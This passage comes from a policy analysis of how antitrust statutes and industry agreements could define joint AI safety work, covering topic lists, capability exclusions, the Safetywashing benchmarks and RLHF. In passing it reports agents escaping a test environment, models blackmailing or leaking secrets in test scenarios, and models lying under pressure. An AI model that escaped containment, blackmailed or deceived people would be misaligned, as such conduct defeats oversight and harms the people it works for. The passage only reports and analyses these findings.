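The NCRPA's protection depends on a list of activities. U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993) defines a joint venture as a group of activities by two or more persons "for the purpose of" any of these:

- theoretical analysis, experiments, or the systematic study of observable facts
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
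- turning scientific findings into practical applications for experiment and demonstration, which includes making and testing "models, prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes"
- producing a product, process or service
- testing in connection with that production
- collecting, exchanging and analyzing research or production information
- any combination of the above

Despite the words "for the purpose of", every item on the list is an activity rather than an intended result. Two companies that pool their experiments to beat a third therefore qualify as easily as two that want to prevent a disaster. The subject of the research doesn't matter either, so joint red-teaming and jointly training a more powerful model both fit several items on the list. Congress could make the definition this broad because a venture that qualifies still faces the rule of reason, and separate exclusions remove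 the most dangerous commercial conduct.

The list has aged well because it did not name technologies, so Congress never had to add the internet or machine learning. The word "models" almost certainly meant physical mock-ups in 1984, but it now reads as if it referred to AI models. Wright's *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* describes the original Act as covering ventures that conduct basic research, theoretical analysis, experiments or technical testing. Congress added production in 1993 and in 2004 extended the Act to organizations that write technical standards. Both amendments added kinds of joint work.

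The partners supply the subject themselves. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, they may notify the Attorney General and the FTC of their identities and the venture's "nature and objectives". One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, describing the planned work in general terms. The partners see the notice beforehand and can withdraw the notification if they dislike it. Their protection begins on publication, or after the 30 days if no notice appears.

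From then on, a plaintiff who wins recovers only actual damages, interest and legal costs if the conduct was "within the scope of a notification". Two developers might notify a venture to build tests of whether AI models can assist cyberattacks, and a year later be jointly training a model to defend against those attacks. A plaintiff could then argue that the notification covered only the tests, and claim triple damages for the training.

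The partners can avoid this by filing an additional notification, which the Act expressly allows. The Act requires them to report a change in membership within 90 days but not a change in the work, so someone at the companies has to notice when the work changes. They could also describe the venture broadly from the start, for example as "AI safety research", but then a judge would have to decide whether joint training is safety research, a dispute that a list is supposed to prevent. Publication by the agencies wouldn't help the partners, because the Act bars either side from using the agencies' handling of a notification to support its case on whether the venture was legal.

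### Kinds of information in the 2014 cybersecurity statement

In April 2014 the DOJ and the FTC wrote for companies whose lawyers had warned them against sharing threat information with competitors. The agencies said they did not consider antitrust "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing" (quoted in Just Security), mostly because of the nature of the information. A threat signature is a pattern that identifies known malicious software, and an IP address identifies a machine on the internet. Neither reveals a company's prices or what it plans to sell.

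Such a list is easy to enforce, because an investigator who opens the shared file can see whether it contains signatures or sales forecasts.

When the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in 2024, they said that the 2014 statement still stood. In May 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to update it. The institute argued that the statement deals with information like threat signatures and IP addresses but does not adequately cover what AI developers now need to exchange, such as information on jailbreaks and data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data).

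The gap exists but is smaller than the institute suggests. A company can share a single jailbreak, a piece of text that defeats a safeguard, with a rival much as it would share a virus signature. But explaining why the jailbreak works may require an engineer to describe how the company trained its model to refuse requests, and explaining the fix may require describing the training data, which is all information a rival would pay for.

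Capabilities are even harder to put on a topic list. Mondaq places discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment close to the competitive line. Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, alluded to the 2014 statement in September when he invited AI developers to bring him their concerns, and the DOJ is reportedly considering new guidance. The agencies could easily add jailbreaks to the 2014 list, but adding capabilities would reassure rivals who tell each other how good their unreleased products are.

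### The Frontier Model Forum's two lists

The Forum's members have already agreed to share information about capabilities. All six signed an agreement in March 2025, after a year in which their experts and lawyers worked out what it should cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* calls the sharing "narrowly scoped" and restricts it to members. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives the three categories that it covers "at this stage":

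1. Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks, data poisoning "or other attempts to bypass model safeguards".
2. Threats of unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulation of them, such as potential attackers, their methods and cyber-threat indicators.
3. Capabilities of concern, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy.

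The agreement has a second list, which limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine permitted uses: threat detection, safe development of models, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, safety guidance, monitoring systems and vulnerability assessments. The members have added a purpose test to most of these topics, with conditions such as "for safety and security purposes only".

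The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the members had shared jailbreak repositories and information about security vulnerabilities. They had also used the agreement to develop practices and test data for handling dual-use prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers. It says the scope is narrow mainly because a short list brings together teams working on the same problem and gives them information they need. This is a sensible reason for a list, and it is unrelated to antitrust.

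### Why the members had not discussed countering distillation

Distillation is a good test of the Forum's list because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all complained about it publicly, but the list doesn't mention it. Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June 2026 that the members had not discussed how to counter it. Either the agreement did not allow the discussion, or antitrust worries prevented it regardless of the agreement.

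Identifying distillation fits the agreement fairly well, because someone who opens thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy a model is gaining unauthorized access and is a potential attacker. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were already sharing information through the Forum to detect the practice, and OpenAI confirmed its participation. The Forum had not announced any change to the three categories, so the companies presumably thought the existing wording was enough.

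Countering distillation fits less well, because all three categories describe dangers rather than defenses. The 2015 cybersecurity statute, by contrast, protects the exchange of defensive measures as well as threat indicators. A Forum member may use what it learns to improve its own safeguards, but the published categories don't plainly cover two members designing a defense together. By Meserole's account, the conversation also stopped at joint design.

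Even so, antitrust caution is the better explanation, because the members wrote the list and could add defenses to it at any time. They also don't seem to have read it strictly, since the Forum's February update lists "enhanced safety protocols" among the things members shared, which sound like defenses.

The companies' requests also suggest that the obstacle is unclear law rather than the Forum's wording. Legis1's account of the hearing attributes the remark about countering distillation to the director, but it is not in his written testimony. There, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Six days later, Anthropic wrote to two senators asking Congress to clarify the antitrust rules so that American developers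 could share ways of detecting and preventing distillation, as RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. If Anthropic had thought the Forum's wording was the obstacle, it would have gone to the other five members first.

An effective response may also require joint refusals of service or coordinated releases, which no amendment to a list of shareable information would make lawful. The narrow wording probably comes from the same caution, given how long the members' lawyers spent on it.

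The companies' account deserves a little skepticism because they want legal protection, which gives them a reason to describe the law as the obstacle. Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division until recently, thinks legitimate cooperation on security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Just Security, which supports new legislation, concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart. A developer that shares its list of suspicious accounts reveals something about its customers and how well it polices them.

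### Three research agendas as topic lists

Researchers wrote the best-known lists of AI safety topics to attract people to neglected problems. The lists' publication dates make them useful for studying how a topic list ages.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) names five problems and illustrates them with a cleaning robot. The robot should not knock over a vase to finish sooner (avoiding side effects) or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). It should learn from limited human checking (scalable oversight), try new methods without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and cope when it moves from an office to a factory (distributional shift).

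*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) groups research under four headings. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attacks. Monitoring covers detecting anomalies and hidden functions, and checking that a model's outputs are honest. Alignment means giving models goals that people want. Systemic safety covers the surroundings in which AI operates, including the use of machine learning in cyberdefense.

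*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of researchers from several countries. It divides AI safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment, which includes monitoring them and intervening.

Suppose that two developers had attached one of these lists to a contract in the year it appeared, and in 2026 their engineers propose four projects:

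- Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, to catch it planning something harmful.
- Containment means keeping AI agents inside the environment where they are supposed to work.
- Work on distillation means detecting and stopping it.
- Oversight of automated AI research means checking the work of AI systems that themselves do research on AI.

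A judge reading a contract would begin with the headings, so the comparison does too.

| Project in 2026 | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | *Unsolved Problems* (2021) | *Singapore Consensus* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Only by stretching "scalable oversight" | Covers, under monitoring | Covers, under control |
| Containment of agents | Only by stretching "safe exploration" | Only by stretching "monitoring" | Covers, under control |
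| Distillation | Misses | Only by stretching "anomaly detection" or "cyberdefense" | Only by stretching "control" to include policing accounts |
| Oversight of automated AI research | Covers, under scalable oversight | Only by stretching "monitoring" or "alignment" | Covers, under control |

Newer lists do better overall, though the oldest list covers what is arguably the newest project. No AI system could run a research program in 2016, but the list's "scalable oversight" item names the problem of supervising a system when people can't check everything it does. AI systems that run experiments faster than anyone can read the results pose that same problem. An item that names a problem can therefore stay relevant through several generations of techniques.

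Lists can also miss topics that are already known, as distillation shows. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the technique in 2015, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, so all three groups could have known about it. But their agendas are mainly about making a model behave well, and distillation matters here as a way for somebody else to take the model. *Concrete Problems* mentions security and abuse as neighboring fields but leaves them out of its five problems because its subject is different. A lawyer who borrowed that list for a contract would have left them out too.

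The Singapore Consensus has had little time to become outdated. Chain-of-thought monitoring became a prominent shared concern two months after the Consensus was published, when Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, urged developers to study and preserve the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning. The group included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Consensus's term "monitoring" easily covers this subject. Containment is less clearly covered than it appears in the table, because the Consensus presents control as something that happens after deployment, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A plaintiff could argue that a contract using the Consensus's wording does not cover test environments.

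A subject that the list covers only if its terms are stretched is more dangerous for the partners than one it omits entirely. When the list plainly omits distillation, the lawyer says no and the partners can discuss an amendment. When a project might count as "anomaly detection", a cautious lawyer says no, a bolder one says yes, and a court may disagree three years later. Half of the table's cells are ambiguous in this way.

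### Keeping a list current

Drafters can write broad headings that name problems or dangers instead of methods. Toner (2026) advised that efforts against distillation should centre on measures, such as sharing threat intelligence, that also help with other threats. By the same reasoning, a heading for threats to models is better than one for distillation, because it will still be useful when attackers change methods.

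The Singapore Consensus covers three of the four projects partly because its headings are so broad, but that breadth also admits other work. The heading "Developing trustworthy systems" would cover a great deal of ordinary model training, because customers also want systems they can trust. A lawyer deciding whether a project is about trustworthiness is almost back to judging its purpose.

Partners can also list the topics in an annex that they amend by vote, without changing the main agreement. Such an amendment can take an afternoon, whereas Congress took nine years to add production to the research venture statute.

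However, an amendment is a decision by competitors about what to work on together. If they vote a topic down, a plaintiff may describe the vote as an agreement not to research it. A member that is ahead on a topic also has a reason to vote against sharing it. If the partners have notified the government of their venture, the notification may not cover a new topic until they file again.

A topic list that can be amended may still go unchanged. The Forum said in March 2025 that it aimed to refine its information sharing over time. It published the same three categories, in nearly the same words, in February and May 2026, although distillation had by then become a major complaint of three of its members.

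Sunset dates force a review, and they work best when each topic expires separately, after, say, two years, unless the partners renew it. The partners can then drop subjects that have become commercial, which few people would propose without a review. But a missed renewal can remove protection in the middle of a project, and the 2015 cybersecurity statute, which has lapsed twice, shows that a deadline doesn't always produce a decision. The contract or statute should at least state that work done before the expiry date keeps its protection. A member can also win a concession on something else by holding up the renewal of a topic that everyone needs.

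A catch-all item, such as "and similar risks", covers what the drafters failed to foresee. American courts usually read such general words as covering only things of the same kind as the listed items, a rule called *ejusdem generis*. The Forum's phrase "or other attempts to bypass model safeguards" is a good catch-all because it defines the kind of thing it covers. It includes a new jailbreaking technique, but it includes distillation through fraudulent accounts only if account checks count as a model safeguard. The phrase "any combination" in the research venture statute only lets partners combine items already listed, so it adds nothing new.

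Adding an open catch-all like "any other safety research" defeats the point of listing topics. Every dispute would be about the catch-all, so the clause would become a purpose test with examples.

The choice among these devices depends mostly on where the list appears. Statutes are slow to amend, so broad problem headings are worth the extra disputes there. Competitors who write their own agreement can use narrower items, provided they set expiry dates and actually hold the vote.

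### Whether a list resists pretext

A topic list works well against crude pretexts. If partners try to coordinate release dates under the heading "jailbreaks", they have to exchange something that is plainly not a jailbreak, and the file they exchanged is evidence of it.

But companies can pursue a listed topic for a commercial reason, and the list gives no ground for objecting. In 2017, a year after *Concrete Problems* listed scalable oversight as a research topic, researchers at the rival laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI systems on human judgments of which behavior is better. The work fits that topic closely, and several of its authors cared a great deal about safety. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, and it helped turn language models into a product that hundreds of millions of people use. A list that included scalable oversight would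 have permitted the project both in 2017 and after its commercial value became obvious, without anyone needing to lie about the topic.

Some proposed topics have commercial value from the start. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a safe harbor for AI safety that covers model drift, a gradual change in how a model behaves, and hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact. Hallucinations can hurt people, but they are also one of the main reasons businesses hesitate to buy AI, and developers compete hard to reduce them. A safe harbor that listed hallucinations would let rivals work together on one of the most valuable features of their products.

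The Forum's capabilities category has the same weakness. A developer that warns other members about an unreleased model's skill at cyberattacks also tells them how strong its next product is, and may reveal roughly when to expect it. Model autonomy, another of the Forum's examples, includes the ability to work for a long time without help, which is what customers want from a coding agent. A rival's product team would learn as much from such a warning as its safety team would, even if the warning is sincere and important.

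The best argument for preferring a topic list to a purpose test is that motive shouldn't matter. If two developers fix jailbreaks together because their customers demand it, the public still gets safer models. That is true, but the partners may also learn other things while doing the listed work, and may then compete less.

A drafter can respond by choosing items with little commercial value. The Singapore Consensus similarly points to areas of mutual interest, where sharing gives a competitor little advantage, and compares them to the safety information that rival aircraft makers exchange. An IP address is worth almost nothing to a competitor, so the 2014 list resists pretext about as well as any clause could. The other two kinds of list offer less protection, because a list of research subjects doesn't limit what engineers tell each other while they work, and a list of activities doesn't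 even limit the subject.

The Forum's members chose to share commercially valuable information and to control it through their list of permitted uses. Most of the nine uses are defensive, but "Safe development of models" allows a recipient to generate synthetic training data and fine-tune its own model to close known safety gaps. A member that shares jailbreaks for this purpose cannot see whether the recipient's training only taught the model to refuse dangerous requests or also made it better at other tasks.

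## Defining permitted work by excluding capability research

An exclusion bars certain activities from joint work, so it could address the worry that a rival will use shared jailbreaks to improve its model at other tasks. American courts have dealt for more than a century with the commercial acts that a conduct exclusion bars, but they have no settled meaning of "capable" to use when applying a capability exclusion.

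### What the research venture statute keeps out

The NCRPA's activity list is so broad that the Act relies on its exclusions to keep research ventures from becoming cartels. U.S. Congress wrote eight of them. A protected joint venture does not include:

1. exchanging information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the venture reasonably requires it
2. agreements about how members market or provide any product or service, apart from sharing the venture's own output among themselves and licensing its inventions
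3. agreements that restrict or require a member's other research, or its sale or sharing of outside inventions, unless they are reasonably required to prevent misuse of confidential information or of the venture's results
4. dividing a market with a competitor
5. exchanging information on production outside the venture, unless the venture reasonably requires it
6. agreements that restrict or require production outside the venture
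7. using existing facilities for the venture's production, unless the product or technology is new
8. any other agreement that restricts or requires a member's activities, alone or with others, unless the venture reasonably requires it

An excluded act falls outside the definition of a joint venture, so for that act the companies lose the limit on damages and the guarantee that a court will apply the rule of reason. The act is not automatically illegal, but a court judges it under ordinary antitrust law.

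The item on members' other research matters most to AI developers. Suppose two of them study how to contain groups of agents together. They may promise not to pass each other's confidential test data to their product teams, because that promise prevents misuse. But if they also promise not to train any model above a certain size during the study, the Act doesn't cover that promise, because it restricts their research without protecting anyone's secrets.

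Holland & Knight lists three things that Amodei suggested developers might jointly limit: the computing power they use for training, the structure of their training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. All three are limits on members' own research, so a pause based on them would not benefit from the Act.

The same distinction affects how a drafter should word a capability exclusion. "The joint project will not include capability research" limits only the project, so each company can still do that research alone. If the clause instead reads "The parties will not conduct capability research during the project," it limits the companies and closely resembles the pause the plaintiffs are suing over.

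### Why courts can apply conduct exclusions

Each of the eight items describes conduct between competitors, and such conduct leaves evidence that a judge can understand without knowing anything about neural networks. Courts can also draw on a long line of cases about prices, output and market division.

Four of the items, including the one on price information, depend on what is "reasonably required". That phrase leaves room for argument, but judges already ask a similar question about ancillary restraints. If two developers test each other's unreleased models, each must tell the other when a test copy will be ready. Sharing the public release date is harder to justify, and nobody needs the price to run a test. Market division has no such exception, so partners can't argue that their project needed it.

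The word "production" suits AI less well. A car maker designs a car before building it, but a training run is both the experiment and the manufacture of the product. Two developers who compare details of their training runs could therefore be exchanging research information, which the Act protects, or production information, which the Act protects only if the venture reasonably requires it.

Otherwise these exclusions have lasted as well as the Act's activity list. Congress revised them in the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993) to fit joint production, but it has not had to rewrite them because of new technology.

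Conduct exclusions don't prevent joint projects that improve the partners' products. Two developers could make both their models much better at accounting without discussing prices or release dates. That was acceptable to Congress, which wanted to encourage joint research. Drafters who want rivals to cooperate on safety but keep competing on everything else also need a capability exclusion.

### Capability work defined by subject

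A capability exclusion can mistakenly bar safety work (a false positive) or allow capability work (a false negative). How often each error occurs depends on how the clause defines capability work.

The simplest way to define capability research is to list the subjects it covers, such as pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), model architecture and coding. Unlike an outdated list of permitted topics, which keeps out new projects, an outdated list of exclusions allows them. A list of exclusions written in 2020 would probably have omitted training models to reason at length before they answer, which became a major source of progress from 2024.

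A drafter could instead describe the kind of result that safety research produces. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do and aims at good average performance, from alignment research, which must show what a system can't be made to do and limit the worst outcomes. The forum post *Defining alignment research* also emphasizes worst-case behavior, along with work that explains how neural networks function.

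This contrast helps, but an exclusion based on it would bar dangerous-capability testing, which aims to show what a model can do. To find out whether a model could help design a pathogen, testers have to get its best performance, and the prompts and tools that do so would also help paying customers.

The worst false negatives would come from work on reliability. A company that lets an AI agent make payments cares about the worst case as much as safety researchers do. Work that prevents rare blunders would count as safety research, but it could also decide which developer wins that company's contract.

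Another approach is to define safety research and treat everything else as capability work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a simple definition, under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Used as a scope clause, this definition is another purpose test. According to the paper, many safety researchers would probably accept it, yet the field treats some research on preventing harm as marginal or as not safety research. Two companies could therefore agree on the definition and still classify the same project differently.

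*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 call for research proposals from the U.S. National Science Foundation, starts from the premise that safety takes more than better accuracy and efficiency. That premise is a good reason to reject the claim that a bigger model is a safer one, but it settles few of the harder cases.

### Capability work defined by team or product

It is easier to check which team researchers belong to than what they plan to study. A clause might therefore permit only work by the companies' safety teams, or bar work that serves a commercial product.

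The weakness of a team rule is that each company decides who is on which team. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe "safety by association", in which research counts as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. They write that some of this work would be a standard capability paper if it were reframed and had a different author list. A team rule would write this habit into a contract. A company could move an engineer to its safety team and assign her to the joint project the next day.

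The rule would also keep out people the project needs. The engineers who isolate test environments often belong to an infrastructure group, and the people who spot fraudulent accounts may work in payments. Excluding them would weaken work on containment and distillation, two of the strongest candidates for cooperation.

A ban on work that serves a product is stricter than it looks. A defense against jailbreaks protects the public only if it is in the model that the public uses, so the ban would exclude the defenses that protect the public.

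Team names also change quickly. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, so within a year a contract permitting that team's work would have named a team that no longer existed.

### *Safetywashing* and the capability score

A clause could require measuring whether a project makes models better at general tasks, instead of relying on labels. The best-known attempt to separate safety from capability by measurement is a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, which tested benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) rather than projects. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

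Researchers collected models' results on twelve capability benchmarks, such as MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score was its position along that combination. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the twelve benchmarks for 26 chat models and 78.3% for 27 base models, which have had no training in conversation.

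Next, Ren and colleagues compared the chat models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety benchmark, after arranging every scale so that higher meant safer. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 100% when two rankings have the same order, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when more capable models tend to be less safe. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at close to that level adds little information. They counted any correlation under 40% as low.

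| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with the capability score |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | 78.7% (MT-Bench), 62.1% (Chatbot Arena) |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% (ETHICS) |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% (TruthfulQA) |
| Scalable oversight | 77.7% (GPQA), 88.8% (QuALITY) |
| Robustness to older kinds of tricky text | 81.5% (ANLI), 65.5% (AdvGLUE), 45.8% (AdvGLUE++) |
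| Bias | 33.2% (Discrim-Eval), 28.5% (CrowS-Pairs), −37.3% (BBQ, ambiguous questions) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −28.4%, −31.4% and −42.8% (three kinds of attack) |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% (MACHIAVELLI) |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% (Sycophancy) |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81.1% (chemical), −86.0% (cyber), −87.5% (biological) |

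Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked general capability. They found much the same when they compared benchmark scores with the amount of computation used to train the models. On TruthfulQA, for example, the correlation was 83.1%.

The results count against defining permitted work by subject, because some benchmarks correlated with capability while others on the same subject did not. Robustness to older kinds of tricky text correlated with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not. Models that knew more about ethics were generally more capable, but more capable models did not behave better in the text games.

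Even two measures of the same property can disagree. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score. That score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the calibration error alone. Partners who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the work counted as capability research.

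A drafter should not turn the table directly into an exclusion, because the correlations were measured across different models and a clause has to be applied to individual projects. Larger models did better on TruthfulQA, but two developers who corrected fifty popular myths in their models would raise their scores on it without making the models better at mathematics or coding. The figures also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they may not hold for newer models.

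### What later measurements changed

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether the recorded actions of an AI agent were unsafe. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU results. When they counted only how often a model recognized harmless records as harmless, the correlation was 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models, before they added eleven more.

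The headline score was also flawed because a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.690, a higher score than five of the 21 real models with valid results.

Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and good behavior was similarly unstable. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak secrets, the correlation was −0.44 among the original 21 models, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse. It was −0.16 after newer models brought the total to 40, but the uncertainty was too large to show whether the relationship had really changed. They are independent researchers who ran each model once per benchmark, so their results are also provisional, but they are still a good reason not to base a legal line on a correlation from a few models.

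Other work supports the idea that safety and capability do not always improve together. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether models would lie under pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training, at a correlation of 87.3%, but larger models still lied, and no model was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes safety and capability improvements as only partially correlated. It reports that training aimed at safe behavior reduced vulnerability substantially more than general progress would predict.

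An experiment on a single model is more useful for a scope clause than a comparison of many models. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes such an experiment for testing safety benchmarks, in which researchers change a model's simulated personality, check that its general ability stays constant, and see whether its safety score changes. A clause could adapt this design to test whether applying the partners' method to a model changes its general ability.

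### A one-point threshold, worked through

Suppose a clause excludes any method that raises a model's score on general benchmarks by more than one percentage point. Two developers have made training data that teaches a model to resist jailbreaks. They train one copy of a model with the data and one without it, then give both the same 500 knowledge questions, the same number that Wang and colleagues sampled from MMLU. The other numbers in this example are invented.

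The copy without the data answers 400 of 500 questions correctly (80.0%), and the copy with it answers 408 (81.6%). The clause excludes the method because of this 1.6-point gain.

But the verdict is mostly noise. Suppose the copies differed on 40 questions, with the new one gaining 24 and losing 16. If the data had no effect on general ability, those 40 questions would split like coin tosses, and the standard error of the net gain would be about √40, or 6.3 questions (1.3 points). The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly −0.9 to +4.1 points, so the true effect could be a slight loss or four times the limit. If the copies differed on the same share of questions in a larger test, the partners would need about 12,000 questions to narrow the interval to ±0.5 points.

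The side with the burden of proof would therefore lose, because neither the partners nor an objector could show whether the gain was above or below one point.

The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Say the partners test the method on four of them:

| Benchmark | Change in score |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | +1.6 points |
| Graduate-level science | +0.5 points |
| Mathematics | −1.5 points |
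| Following instructions | +6.0 points |

The average of the first three is +0.2 points, and the clause permits the method. If the partners replace mathematics with following instructions, the average is +2.7 points and the clause excludes the method. Ren and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks of answers people prefer correlate with capability, which is a reason to count instruction following. A reason not to count it is that the method was meant to teach following an instruction to refuse dangerous requests.

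A contract can't solve this by referring to "standard benchmarks", because researchers seldom report the uncertainty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in general, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

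Thresholds also stop working as models approach a benchmark's maximum score. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study of sixty popular benchmarks in which the best models' scores were clustered to a high or very high degree on 29. If a model already scores 99.5%, no method can raise its score by a full point, so a clause tied to that benchmark would permit everything. The partners could change the benchmarks every year, but then they would have to renegotiate the limit each time.

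A threshold for each project also allows scope drift. Ten methods that each add 0.9 points would all pass, but together they could improve a model by nine points. A limit on the running total would prevent this, but it would also exclude a valuable tenth project because of the nine before it.

The test would miss some capability work. Discovering how models store facts changes no model, so its measured effect is zero, but the findings might lead to a better design two years later.

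*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers a less strict standard. It calls the capability gains that come from safety work "capabilities externalities" and recommends that researchers report them alongside their safety results and improve the balance between the two. Under such a clause, a large gain in jailbreak resistance could justify a small gain in general ability. The partners would still have to decide how large a safety gain justifies a given capability gain, and the two have no natural common scale.

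The greatest practical problem is that a company lawyer has to approve a project before it starts, while the partners can measure its effect only after they have done the work. A threshold could still control whether they put a finished method into their products, but by then engineers at both companies would know how it works.

### Capability work defined by foreseeable use

A clause could exclude work if the partners can foresee that it will mainly improve their products. Unlike a benchmark, this definition can cover the project on how models store facts. The forum post *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues for this way of thinking. It holds that the effect of a technical advance depends on who receives it and how they use it, so researchers have to work out how others will use their ideas.

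Partners could record their forecast before each project. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly suggests that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of its dual-use risks. The paper focuses mainly on misuse. A technique that gives a developer fine control over a model could also give that control to someone who wants to do harm. Neither a benchmark of general ability nor an exclusion based only on commercial use would catch that danger.

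Without the word "mainly", the clause would exclude nearly everything, because safer models sell better. But the word also requires the partners to weigh benefits that nobody has measured yet, so a motivated partner can easily argue for the classification it prefers.

The wording wouldn't go out of date, since it names no technique or benchmark, but individual forecasts would. A judge reviewing a project five years later will know how the companies used it and will find it hard to believe that they didn't foresee that use. A dated, written forecast would give honest researchers some protection.

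### Human feedback under a 2017 exclusion

The four definitions can be compared on a real project, the 2017 work by OpenAI and DeepMind on the method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People often can't write down exactly what they want a system to do, and a system that pursues a badly written goal may do something they never intended. The researchers addressed this safety problem by showing people pairs of short video clips of an AI agent's behavior and asking which was better. A second model was trained to predict the answers, and the agent learned to behave in ways that model predicted people would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

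Paul Christiano, the paper's lead author, had gone to OpenAI to work on alignment and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarizing and then for following instructions in general. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It released ChatGPT that November. Some form of training on human preferences is now a standard step in making a language model useful.

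Suppose that OpenAI and DeepMind had signed a capability exclusion in 2017.

If it had defined capability work by subject, it would almost certainly have named reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. DeepMind's AlphaGo had used it to beat one of the world's best Go players the year before. The exclusion would have ruled out the project from the start.

A rule based on which team does the work would have permitted the project, because alignment researchers ran it. The rule might have continued to permit their work, up to and including a commercial chatbot.

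A benchmark threshold would probably have admitted it as well. Atari games were a common test of AI agents in 2017, and agents trained on human feedback usually did no better than agents trained on the game's own score. Even in 2022, OpenAI found that training on human feedback at first lowered its models' results on several standard academic tests. A clause based on academic ability would have permitted one of the most commercially important advances of the decade. A clause based on users' preferences would have excluded it, but few people in 2017 would have thought to include them.

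The project would probably have been allowed under a foreseeable-use clause, even with an honest forecast. The partners could have predicted that the method would help wherever goals are hard to specify, but hardly anyone would have predicted ChatGPT.

Researchers still disagree about whether it would have been good to stop the early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post defending that work, one commenter guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The commenter credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback. Another commenter doubted that the early research made so much difference, because they thought the team that built ChatGPT would have done the same thing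 or something equally good anyway.

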